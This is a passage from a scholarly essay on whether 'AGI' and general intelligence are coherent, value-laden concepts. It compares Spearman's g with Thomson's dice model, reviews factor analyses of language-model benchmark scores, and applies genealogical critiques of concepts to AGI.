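| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | Partly, as a total | Yes | No | No | No |

Bender and Hanna are therefore largely right that current definitions rank minds on a scale, and OpenAI's is the only clear exception. But none of the five definitions requires anyone to believe that intelligence is inborn, that it makes one person worth more than another, or that it confers authority. Eugenicists needed these assumptions to justify sterilisation on the basis of test scores, and anyone using one of these definitions to defend such a policy today would have to add them.

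People who use a definition may still hold assumptions that the definition leaves out. In the introduction to their 2007 paper, for example, Legg and Hutter wrote that disputes over intelligence concern "how we measure and value humans". They then cited Gottfredson's editorial as evidence that experts broadly agree on how to measure intelligence. The citation gives some indication of whom they trusted, but their formula doesn't depend on the editorial.

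The claim that more intelligence is better also has critics who do not mention eugenics. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) judges general intelligence by how long its possessors survive. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens*, after about 300,000 years, already faces threats of its own making. The comparison is uneven because it sets a group of related animals against a single species. Choosing survival as the standard is also a value judgement. Klotz's argument is more relevant to people who want to build AGI than to those who only want to define it.

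### Whether a definition can be purely descriptive

A definition could pass all five checks and still have values built into it. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart think that every definition of intelligence does, because intelligence is a thick concept. Their argument has four steps:

1. A thick concept describes and evaluates at once.
2. Anyone who defines or measures such a concept has to decide what falls under it, and that decision depends partly on what they think is desirable.
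3. Intelligence is a thick concept.
4. So anyone who defines intelligence, in people or in machines, relies on values.

They add that AGI is also a technology that people hope to build. Defining it sets a target, so whoever defines it has to consider what is worth building.

As evidence, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show that researchers have made the same choices very differently. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee, but the DeepMind levels leave out physical tasks. Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, suggested testing whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a means to any goal, so an agent that pursues a pointless goal very effectively counts as highly intelligent. A definition could instead include the ability to judge which goals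 are worth pursuing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that this choice affects what people build, since a machine that can question its goals is very different from one that only carries them out.

One could reply that a definition can simply be a convention. On this view, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call deflationary, "AGI" is shorthand for certain results on certain tests, just as "g" can be shorthand for a pattern of correlations. The DeepMind researchers initially took a similar approach, since they wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress.

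Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that such projects don't stay neutral. The best categories for assessing risk may not be the best for measuring progress, and choosing between them requires deciding which risks matter. The DeepMind team also rejected Suleyman's definition partly because it might create alignment risks, which is a concern about consequences, not accuracy. Critics say that even the levels for self-driving cars, which engineers presented as a way to simplify communication, promote one vision of the future of transport.

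This answer shows that people have values in mind when they choose a definition, but not that they must make a value judgement each time they apply it. Seismologists could grade earthquakes by the energy released or by the damage done, and their interests decide which scale they use. Yet "this earthquake had a magnitude of 7" is a plain description, and someone who thinks the other scale is more important can agree that it is true. If the argument about AGI establishes only that interests guide the choice of definition, it applies to earthquakes too and doesn't depend on intelligence being a thick concept.

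A purely descriptive definition is possible, but the ones in use are only partly descriptive. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, a grader can mark arithmetic without deciding what is desirable, but has to decide that when judging whether a system writes with clarity and "good sentence structure" and whether its voice sounds natural.

The word "intelligence" brings in further values because people use it as praise. Researchers can check for this by replacing "AGI score" with a neutral label, such as "ten-domain score", and seeing which conclusions still seem justified. The change doesn't weaken the claim that GPT-5 had a higher ten-domain score than GPT-4, but it makes clear that we would need a reason to build a system that scores 100%.

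Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state the values in their definitions openly, and they want more people to have a say in choosing those values. They do not regard values in a definition as a flaw, so their argument is a reason to ask who chose a definition and for what purpose, but not to drop the concept of general intelligence.

### General intelligence without a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against the first two assumptions. They reject what they call the linear model, on which all intelligent beings have at least a rough place on one scale, and AI moves up it from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. They accept that some systems are more general than others, but deny that anyone can reduce generality to one number without making arbitrary choices.

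In one thought experiment, a model of intelligence consists of a full list of mental tasks, a weight for each, and a rule for combining the results. Model X might give a system a score of 3.56, but an equally plausible Model Y would give it a very different score. Using humans as the standard is still arbitrary, because people find language easy and abstract logic hard, and a standard based on our strengths will make other minds look worse than one based on our weaknesses.

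Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities in ways that are unfamiliar to us. Test results can therefore make an AI seem less or more capable than it is. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people who see optical illusions, and neither failure alone proves a general lack of intelligence. A high IQ score also doesn't show that a language model has the other abilities that usually come with such a score in people.

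Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest when two systems have different strengths. When one system is at least as good as another at everything, the choice of weights doesn't affect which ranks higher. In the table of ten domains, GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in every row, so it ranks higher under any weights that give some credit to a domain where it improved. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept some comparisons of this kind, granting that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric". People can therefore rank some pairs of minds without assuming that they can rank every pair.

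How much a single number leaves out also depends on how strongly abilities are actually correlated. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel say, it loses a great deal if the correlation is weak. If abilities were strongly correlated, a total score would be a fair summary even with somewhat arbitrary weights.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes the wider dispute between realists, who think intelligence is a single universal capacity, and pluralists, who think it consists of many context-dependent capacities. The paper classifies Legg and Hutter's formula as realist because the formula adds up results from different environments, which assumes that those results are comparable. But a decathlon also adds up scores from different events, so adding up scores is at most weak evidence of belief in a single capacity.

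A difficulty for pluralism is that if every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then so does nearly every species that has survived, and as Oldenburg and colleagues note, the word no longer distinguishes anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this by still saying that a system has more general intelligence if it can achieve a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's verbal definition without the formula. Their view shows that one can keep the concept of general intelligence without assuming that it is one quantity.

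### Whether general intelligence is already here

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in the journal *Nature* that current AI systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of their case, along with replies from other philosophers. Chen and his co-authors take a generally intelligent system to be one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They say that there is no sharp threshold, but that humans clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly lack it. We judge other people by their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should judge machines the same way.

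Their argument requires that general intelligence exists, though not that it can be measured on a scale, since people can agree on clear cases without one. Chen and his co-authors mention the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans, and set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". That is reasonable in a short commentary, but they are assuming what some critics dispute. Kenny Easwaran, one of the philosophers who replied, doubted their suggestion that Turing would have shared this assumption. Easwaran wrote that Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, but that it isn't clear he would have applied it to intelligence.

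Tim Maudlin objected to relying on behaviour to judge intelligence. A large enough table of ready-made answers could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks it isn't biased to ask how a system produces its answers, because we know other people produce theirs in roughly the way we do. Similarly, a shopper can identify fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that someone has been making convincing imitations.

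Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the commentary. It defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics say that this includes controlling a body, it accuses them of "an anthropocentric bias".

The disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is partly about definitions. A system that answers expert questions well but can't store new memories could meet Chen and his co-authors' definition of AGI yet score well below 100% across Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that there is no single answer to whether AGI has arrived, because general intelligence is a matter of degree in many dimensions.

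Chen and his co-authors also compare the arrival of these machines to the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin, and write that it "invites us to rethink our standing". The comparison makes sense only if humanity's standing depended partly on being the most intelligent species. That idea is related to the old assumption that intelligence determines rank, although they don't suggest that intelligent machines should have authority over people. Their main argument doesn't depend on the comparison, since someone could accept that a machine is generally intelligent and see no reason to think differently about the worth of human beings.

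## Testing whether scores show one general ability

A single score leaves out less when the abilities behind it go together closely, which researchers can measure. In people they go together fairly closely, so someone who knows more words than average will probably also be better than average at arithmetic and at puzzles with shapes. Ilić and Gignac (2023) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that human mental tests correlate with one another at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. A correlation of 0 means that scores on one test don't help predict scores on the other, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold.

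### From correlations to g

Spearman explained the pattern by supposing that every test draws partly on the same thing, g. In the modern version of this idea, a person's score on a test is the sum of two parts. The first is the person's level of g multiplied by the test's loading, a number that measures how strongly the test depends on g. The second is a remainder specific to that test. If the remainders are uncorrelated, two tests correlate only because both depend on g, and their expected correlation is the product of their loadings.

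Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7, a shape puzzle 0.6 and a memory test 0.5. Vocabulary and arithmetic should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The other five pairs should correlate at 0.48, 0.40, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30.

Researchers start with the correlations and use factor analysis to work back to the loadings. In this example, they could multiply vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and with shapes, then divide by the correlation between arithmetic and shapes. The result, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, is the square of vocabulary's loading. They could also check whether one factor is enough by splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. If one factor is enough, every split gives the same product. Here, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. Spearman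 treated such equalities as a sign of a general factor. Real data match them only roughly, because the people tested are a limited sample.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance, or spread of scores, that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, which average 43.5%. This average is typical of people, since Ilić and Gignac give a human range of 40 to 50%.

### Thomson's dice

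In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916), Godfrey Thomson accepted the correlations but showed that they could arise without a general ability. Thomson invented ten "tests" whose scores were totals of dice, with each die standing for one influence on performance. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards a single test each, and the other 36 counted towards several tests, but never more than five. Thomson and some students threw all the dice 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys, and Thomson applied Spearman's criterion to the results. The scores met the criterion, although no die counted towards all ten tests. Thomson concluded that, as far as the mathematics went, the existence of general ability was "an entirely open question".

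Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, and Spearman objected to this. In later versions Thomson left them to chance. Suppose the mind contains 10,000 small abilities, all independent and equally important. The vocabulary test draws on a random 64% of them, or 6,400, and the arithmetic test on a random 49%, or 4,900. About 49% of the 6,400 will also be among the 4,900, so the tests share about 3,136. Their expected correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of their totals:

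3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56.

The 10,000 cancels out, leaving the square root of the product of the two shares, √(0.64 × 0.49). If the shape puzzle draws on 36% of the abilities and the memory test on 25%, all six correlations match those from the model with g.

| Pair of tests | One general factor | Random shares of small abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56 |
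| Vocabulary and shapes | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 |
| Vocabulary and memory | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.40 |
| Arithmetic and shapes | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 |
| Arithmetic and memory | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | √(0.49 × 0.25) = 0.35 |
| Shapes and memory | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.30 |

The positive correlations are therefore real, but they are not enough to establish what causes them. Measuring them more precisely would not help, since both models predict the same correlations.

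Tredoux objects that Thomson had only divided general ability into pieces. If any of the small abilities can help with any test, each is already part of general ability, and the shares are just squared loadings. The objection is partly right. If we add up all 10,000 of a person's small abilities, the total correlates with the vocabulary test at 0.8, which is exactly that test's loading on g. So g exists in Thomson's model too, but as a total that doesn't itself cause the test scores, just as a country's national income is a real quantity that is high when many industries do well but doesn't make its bakeries productive.

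In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) calls the statistical summary psychometric g and the supposed single cause psychological g. Thomson's model has psychometric g without psychological g. The difference would matter to anyone trying to raise scores. If g is a single cause, whatever raises it should raise every test score in proportion to that test's loading on g. If g is a total of many small abilities, training could improve some that the arithmetic test uses and the memory test does not.

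### The evidence from people

Psychometric g is one of psychology's most reliable findings. Researchers have found it in many cultures and, according to Ilić and Gignac, in dogs, orangutans and deer. Krakauer cites a study in which separately designed sets of tests produced g factors that correlated above 0.95. The finding therefore does not depend on the pupils Spearman tested or on one tester's choice of questions.

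Scores also predict academic achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. In 2015, Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence test scores and school grades, after statistical corrections. Psychologists long put the correlation with job performance at 0.51, but in 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected their data, and lowered the estimate to 0.31. Two years later, a team again led by Sackett used only studies from this century and got 0.22. Correlations of 0.31 and 0.22 account for about 10% and 5% of the variance in job performance, so the tests do predict it, but much less well than many textbooks claimed.

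Neither kind of evidence settles what causes g. Two large and varied sets of tests would draw on most of the same small abilities, so Thomson's model also predicts that their total scores will agree. Jobs draw on many abilities too, so job performance should correlate with test scores for the same reason that tests correlate with each other. Narrower abilities may also improve predictions. *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* reports that researchers agreed around 2000 that specific abilities predicted little beyond g, but have since found cases where they add to the prediction.

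In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities that start out unrelated help one another to grow. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier, so by adulthood the two abilities correlate without any common cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that in Thomson's model, tests correlate because each measures several things at once, so perfectly pure tests, which measure only one thing each, would not correlate at all. Such tests would still correlate under mutualism, so researchers could in principle use them to tell the two models apart, but nobody seems able to make one.

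Critics also call it circular to validate one intelligence test against another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace this complaint to Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. The complaint is weaker when a test is validated by how well it predicts grades or job performance, although grades partly depend on exams that resemble the tests.

Average scores have also risen over the generations, a trend called the Flynn effect. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined data from 31 countries in 2015 and found gains of about 2.8 IQ points per decade since 1909. Scores for reasoning about new problems rose by about 4.1 points per decade, while those for acquired knowledge rose by 2.1. If people had simply gained more of one underlying ability, tests with similar g loadings should have improved by similar amounts. The uneven gains show that large changes in scores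 can come from something other than g. They don't rule out g, since the differences among people alive today may have other causes than the differences between generations.

### General factors in AI benchmarks

Researchers can repeat Spearman's analysis on AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, as a test. Ilić and Gignac did this with public results for language models, after removing thousands of near-copies from their sample. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 19 tasks, including logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and counting objects. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) looked for a general factor before designing their own tests. The most recent analysis, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), used a July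 2026 leaderboard that includes difficult academic questions and "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the leading factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |
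| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of all variance, or 74.5% of shared variance |

Zhu's sample contains 421 entries, but only 96 have scores on all 12 benchmarks, and some of these are the same model with different settings. Kearns's 72% cannot be compared with the human figure of 40 to 50%, because Kearns's is a percentage of shared variance and the human figure is a percentage of all variance. Shared variance leaves out whatever is specific to a single test. In the example with four tests, g accounts for 43.5% of all variance but 100% of shared variance. The other studies suggest that the leading factor accounts for more of the variance in AI models than in people.

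The number of factors found depends partly on the method. Zhu notes that one earlier study found three factors in 29 models and another found eight in 60, and that researchers use different rules for deciding which factors to keep. Kearns's results also changed with the assumed relationship between ability and score. Scores flatten out as they approach 100%, and adjusting for this replaced the dominant factor with two of similar size, which explained 41% and 37% of the shared variance. But when Zhu made a similar adjustment to different data, the leading factor's share rose to 92%.

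The choice of tests matters even more. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly. Three factors fitted much better. One reflected how strictly models refuse requests and another reflected truthfulness, and these two were almost unrelated. One benchmark correlated negatively with others in its group because it penalises models for refusing too much. A general factor therefore appears only if researchers choose tests on which models that do well on one tend to do well on the rest.

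### Why models' scores rise together

If a teacher gave the same tests to children aged six to sixteen, the older ones would do better at reading, arithmetic and long jump. Scores on all three would correlate strongly, even if good readers within each year group were no better at jumping. Differences in release date can similarly raise correlations between AI benchmarks, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variance in scores on the leading factor. In *Benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks but warns that the figure depends on the range of release dates.

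Researchers can correct for this by calculating how far each model's score is above or below what its release date predicts, then repeating the analysis on those differences. Krakauer did this with 19 models, and the leading component fell from 90% of the variance to 77%. In Zhu's data, it fell from 74.5% of the shared variance to 59.6%, though with so few models the true drop could be anything from zero to more than 30 percentage points. Both analyses still found one dominant factor after this correction, so release dates do not fully explain it.

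Size has a similar effect. A model's parameters are the numbers its developer adjusts in training, and models with more of them usually do better on all kinds of tasks. When Kearns corrected for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size is a confound if the question is whether models have a general ability apart from their size. But if the question is why some models do better at many things at once, size may be a large part of the answer. Release date is harder to interpret because it is a proxy for better data, better training methods and more computing power, all of which may really improve models.

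Most language models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. As Krakauer points out, this could make scores rise together without any common mechanism. A model that learns from more of the internet will pick up more chemistry, history and programming. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models have already learned. Correlations between existing benchmarks can't settle this, but tests that require a model to learn something new might.

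Test contamination is a more serious problem. Benchmark questions or answers get into the training data, so a model can answer from memory. Contamination of a single benchmark usually weakens its correlation with the others. But if some developers' data contain the answers to many benchmarks, their models will do well on all of them, which will look like general ability. Researchers can check for contamination by testing models on new or altered questions. Kearns cites studies in which rephrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, greatly changed the scores.

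Even clean scores would leave Thomson's question open, because they would look much the same in the two possible worlds described in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things.

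Epoch AI found one small sign of the contingent world. In its data, the leading component captured about half of the variance, and the next one separated models better at acting as agents from those better at vision and advanced mathematics. The second component is called "Claudiness" because the models at the agent end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. This fits Anthropic's known priorities and suggests that effort on one kind of task does not carry over fully to others. But the second component was borderline significant, and Epoch AI calls it weak evidence.

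### Between people and within one person

Psychometric g describes how people differ from one another, and claiming that it also describes something inside each person is a further step. If everyone had exactly the same mental abilities, test scores would vary only by chance, so they would not correlate, and factor analysis would find no g. But people would still reason, remember and calculate as well as they do now. So the size of g in a population does not measure how much any one mind depends on a general faculty.

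A pattern between people can even be the reverse of the pattern within each person. Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Someone who saw only the first pattern might wrongly advise typists to speed up to avoid mistakes.

*Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* treats the claim that g is something within a person as an interpretation of the data. The interpretation may be correct, but a correlation between different people's scores is not good evidence for it. Good evidence would be, for example, a drug that improved people's reasoning, memory and vocabulary together in proportion to the tests' loadings.

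The same caution applies to machines. Haznitrama and colleagues found one strong factor across 156 models. They also tested the spatial working memory of some of the best models by having them search for tokens hidden in boxes. In one version, GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.989 when the same information also came as text. The general factor ranks GPT-5 against other models, but it doesn't explain why a change of format alone affects its score so much. People did better when they could see a record of their earlier moves, which suggests that their problem was remembering, but the models always had that record and still made errors.

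One advantage of studying machines is that researchers can copy them. A developer could take two copies of a model, train only one of them further on programming, and compare the two on mathematics, law and spatial puzzles. If the training improved scores on each benchmark in proportion to its loading on the general factor, that would support the deep explanation. Uneven gains would favour the view that models have many separate abilities. This experiment would provide more evidence about the cause of the general factor than adding another thousand models to a table of correlations.

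### Putting construct validity into practice

A large general factor doesn't by itself show that benchmarks measure what their names suggest. Developers need evidence that each benchmark measures the intended ability and doesn't just duplicate other tests. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

Zhu tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct. The first test was whether they formed a separate factor after a correction for release date. They did not, by the rule Zhu had set in advance. In the second test, Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted the models' scores on it from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The improvement was small but probably not due to chance, although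 it disappeared with a different type of prediction method. The three factors also predicted the academic benchmarks better than the average did. So a single number captures most of the differences between models on these tests but misses some structure that several numbers would preserve.

Even this test compares benchmarks with other benchmarks, much like validating a new intelligence test against an old one. Zhu acknowledges that it doesn't show whether the scores predict how well a model does real professional work. To find out, researchers would have to give models real assignments and have people who don't know the benchmark scores judge the results. Bender made much the same point when she complained about giving GPT-4 a bar exam.

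A summary score may justify ranking one AI model above another, but it gives much less support for saying that one is twice as capable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, since in both cases the size of the intervals depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. An increase in IQ from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as one from 115 to 130.

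Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that AI researchers measure generality, meaning how well a system performs across a range of tasks, and stop assuming that an inner quantity called intelligence explains the results. In support, they show that models' rankings on ARC-AGI puzzles differ considerably from their rankings by human preference. Measuring generality does not require claiming that such an inner quantity explains the results, which correlations cannot establish. Researchers must still choose the tasks and decide how much each should count, and these choices affect any overall score.

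General intelligence is a valid concept if it means only that some systems perform better than others across a wide range of tasks. The benchmark data support such comparisons, as long as researchers name the tasks. If the concept also means that a single inner ability produces the scores, its validity is unproven for both people and machines. The history of mental testing affects neither conclusion. A eugenicist and an egalitarian who gave the same tests to the same pupils would get the same correlations, and both would still have to rule out Thomson's explanation. But they might well choose different tests, which could lead them to find different factors.

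## Telling misuse from function

Even if researchers could measure general intelligence accurately, critics could still object to how people use the concept. If the police compiled a list of where every family in a city worships, its accuracy would not reassure the residents. Telling them that any information can be misused would not help much either, because the police may have made the list for the purpose they fear.

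### Moyn and Tasioulas on human rights

Srinivasan argues that a genealogy can raise or lower people's confidence in a concept, and can also reveal what they accomplish by using it, which practices it helps them sustain, and whose power grows as a result. She reads Friedrich Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) this way. On her reading, Nietzsche cared little about whether moral beliefs are true. He thought that a morality of kindness and equality holds exceptional people back, and that this effect helps explain why it arose and remains so influential. If so, holding them back is the function of that morality and not just a side effect.

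Srinivasan's main recent example is a dispute between the historian Samuel Moyn and the philosopher John Tasioulas. Moyn dates the rise of human rights talk to the 1970s. As Srinivasan summarises him, he suggests that it has served to legitimate Western intervention in former colonies. He also thinks it has allowed global inequality to grow, because it focuses on whether people have enough and not on whether some have far more than others. Tasioulas replied that Moyn was confusing human rights, which are genuine moral demands, with the "fallible practical measures" by which people try to meet them. He wrote that one could just as well complain that justice, mercy and love have not done enough to transform the world.

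Srinivasan thinks this reply misses the point, because Moyn is explaining why human rights talk became so successful, not blaming an ideal. His explanation is that it let powerful governments keep their dominance while appearing to pursue justice. If Moyn is right, the connection between human rights talk and that dominance is not a coincidence, even though it doesn't come from the meaning of "human rights", since someone can demand human rights and oppose every intervention.

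Moyn and Tasioulas could both be right. Tasioulas defends moral claims, such as that no government may torture its prisoners, and Moyn's history gives no reason to doubt them. Moyn's explanation needs its own evidence, since prisoners and their families also had good reasons to talk about human rights. If he is right, we would expect governments to have promoted such talk most where it suited their foreign policy, and to have gone quiet when their allies violated those rights. Even then, by Srinivasan's account, Moyn would want people to keep appealing to human rights but stop treating them as the whole of global justice.

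Srinivasan gives two ways that a concept's effects can explain it, even though they come later. Sometimes people introduce a concept deliberately because they want the effect. In other cases, some unplanned process favours concepts that have the effect, much as natural selection favours useful traits. She admits that it is hard to say what does the selecting in a society. For mental tests, one could imagine universities trying several ways to choose students, and wealthy donors giving more to the universities whose methods happened to admit the donors' children. Those methods would spread even if nobody had set out to design an unfair test. To show that this happened, a historian would need records of the donations and of the methods that universities dropped.

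### Asking who needs a concept

Queloz, whose account of ethical debunking includes the example of chastity, suggests asking who would need a concept in the first place. The answer depends on what people care about, what they are able to do, and their circumstances. People need the concept of causation, for instance, because they want to change things and can intervene to do so. An intelligent tree that could only watch would have no use for it. Once we know what need a concept met, we can ask three questions:

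1. Do we share that need?
2. Does the concept meet it well?
3. Do we object to the concern that it serves?

Queloz uses the concept of honour, an example he takes from the philosopher Francesco Testini, to illustrate the question about sharing a need. Some social scientists think that honour developed among people whose animals were easy to steal and who had no strong authority to protect them. Suppose a thief takes one sheep. Pursuing him would be more trouble than the sheep is worth, so an owner who considers only that will let him go, and other thieves will notice. An owner who cares about his honour will retaliate anyway, so thieves learn to leave his flock alone. People who can rely on police and courts no longer need honour for this purpose. To that extent the concept is pointless for them, though Queloz allows that it may meet other needs.

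A concept may also meet a real need badly. Queloz cites the historian Quentin Skinner's comparison of two conceptions of liberty: the now dominant one, freedom from interference, and an older one, freedom from domination. An enslaved person whose master happens never to interfere is free under the first conception but not the second. Queloz takes Skinner's history to show that the older conception would serve us better, which is a reason to keep the concept of liberty but change our conception of it.

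If we object to the concern a concept serves, we have a reason to get rid of the concept, not merely to stop using it ourselves. Queloz has in mind cases where powerful people use a concept mainly to oppress others. He points out that it may still be rational for those people to use it, so their conflict with those who object is political, and neither side need be making a factual mistake.

The answers to these questions are mixed for AGI. When Legg suggested the name around 2002, almost every AI program did one kind of task, and the few researchers who wanted something broader needed a way to describe their aim. That need is weaker now that a single model can write software, translate and answer legal questions, much as the need for honour is weaker where there are police. A regulator may instead need to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Asking whether the model is AGI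 is a poor way to find out, since it could do this and still fail most definitions of AGI. A company that needs billions of dollars wants a goal that seems worth the money, and AGI meets that need very well. Whether to object to this use of the concept depends on what one thinks of the company's plans.

### Imagined histories and actual functions

The story about sheep is partly a simplified model, and Smyth objects to relying on such models. His article, *Purity and Practical Reason* (*Ergo*, 2023), discusses a method from Queloz's 2021 book. The method starts with an imaginary, simplified society and shows why its members would adopt a concept. This is supposed to give us a reason to keep the concept too, if we have similar needs in similar conditions.

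Smyth argues that two societies can look similar merely because someone describes them in very general terms. In an imagined society where food is scarce, people hunt to avoid starving. People in rich countries also need food, and most of them live near wild animals, but they could stop hunting and still eat. The similarity has to include whatever made the practice useful in the imagined society, which in this case is scarcity.

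Smyth also uses the method to reach an absurd conclusion. In his example, 200 elves with skin of five different colours are poor because they take turns at every job and never get good at any. They all become better off when they divide the work by colour, with green elves hunting and fishing, brown elves healing the sick, and so on. We also have different skin colours and need a division of labour, so the method implies we should be grateful for racial concepts. Smyth says we know better because people have studied the real history. The philosopher Charles Mills, for example, argued that Europeans came to think in racial terms because it let them rationalise slavery and colonial rule.

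Smyth argues that a defender of the method who adds enough realistic detail to remove such mistakes will have studied the actual society and will no longer need the imaginary one. He proposes that investigators start by looking for evidence that a practice exists largely because of some effect, and that they be able to describe how that effect keeps the practice going. People can then decide whether they want the effect. They may disagree, since a model in which everyone benefits from property rights offers little to someone the law treats as property.

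This objection is most damaging when someone uses an imagined history to defend a concept. It does less damage to Queloz's argument about honour, because he says only that one reason for having the concept has gone. But that doesn't tell us how people use the concept now. Some may use it to praise courage and others to control their daughters, and we can't find out which by thinking about herding societies. Imagined histories can suggest what to look for, but only evidence about actual users can show what function a concept has.

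### A test in three questions

Moyn's argument and Smyth's proposal both require evidence about why people keep using a concept. Tasioulas's reply requires separating a concept from what people add to it. Reformers also need to know whether a different concept would make any difference. Someone who suspects that a concept is harmful can therefore ask:

1. Does the harmful use need an extra premise?
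2. Does the harmful effect help explain why the concept persists?
3. Would the harm continue under a neutral substitute?

A harmful use that needs an extra premise is misuse, but it can also be the concept's function. Spearman and Hart imagined requiring a minimum test score for voting. "She may not vote" does not follow from "she has a low score" without a premise about who deserves a vote. But suppose a government kept paying for mental tests only because they gave it an excuse to exclude certain voters. Excluding voters would then be misuse and also part of the reason the tests survived. Refuting the premise might not help much, since officials who wanted to exclude those voters would look for another one.

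Asking whether a substitute would do the same harm shows how much of the harm depends on the concept. Renaming the police list "community data" would change nothing for the residents. Other changes in vocabulary have more effect. Srinivasan notes that when people think of prostitutes as sex workers, it becomes natural to ask whether the law protects their rights at work. But she also warns that systems of domination readily survive such changes. Cave recounts that long before talk of human rights spread, European powers justified conquest as a mission to civilise other peoples. Governments could therefore probably find another justification for intervention if they could no longer appeal to human rights. That doesn't refute Moyn, because governments may still be using human rights to justify intervention even if another concept could replace it.

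The result of this test for AGI depends on the harm. Bender and Hanna's most serious charge is that the concept supports racial hierarchy. None of the current definitions could be used that way without an added premise about race. Supporting racial hierarchy could still be a function of the concept if people kept it partly because it helped them defend such a hierarchy, but the views of two investors don't establish that. Replacing "AGI" with "ten-domain score" would probably make little difference to people who want to rank races, since they have had IQ scores for a century. On present evidence, using AGI to support racial hierarchy would be a misuse of the concept rather than one of its functions.

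### Cave's five hypotheses

Cave offers a broader list of five ways in which the history of intelligence may be influencing debates about AI. He calls them lines of enquiry, and they are best read as hypotheses because the evidence for them is uneven.

| Suggested effect | Evidence that Cave gives | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| People who discuss AI overrate intelligence | A 2014 article by Stephen Hawking and others, and an open letter with some 8,000 signatures | Signs that this belief changes decisions |
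| Prizing intelligence keeps women and Black people out of technology | Studies of academic fields and of managers | A study of AI companies that separates this cause from others |
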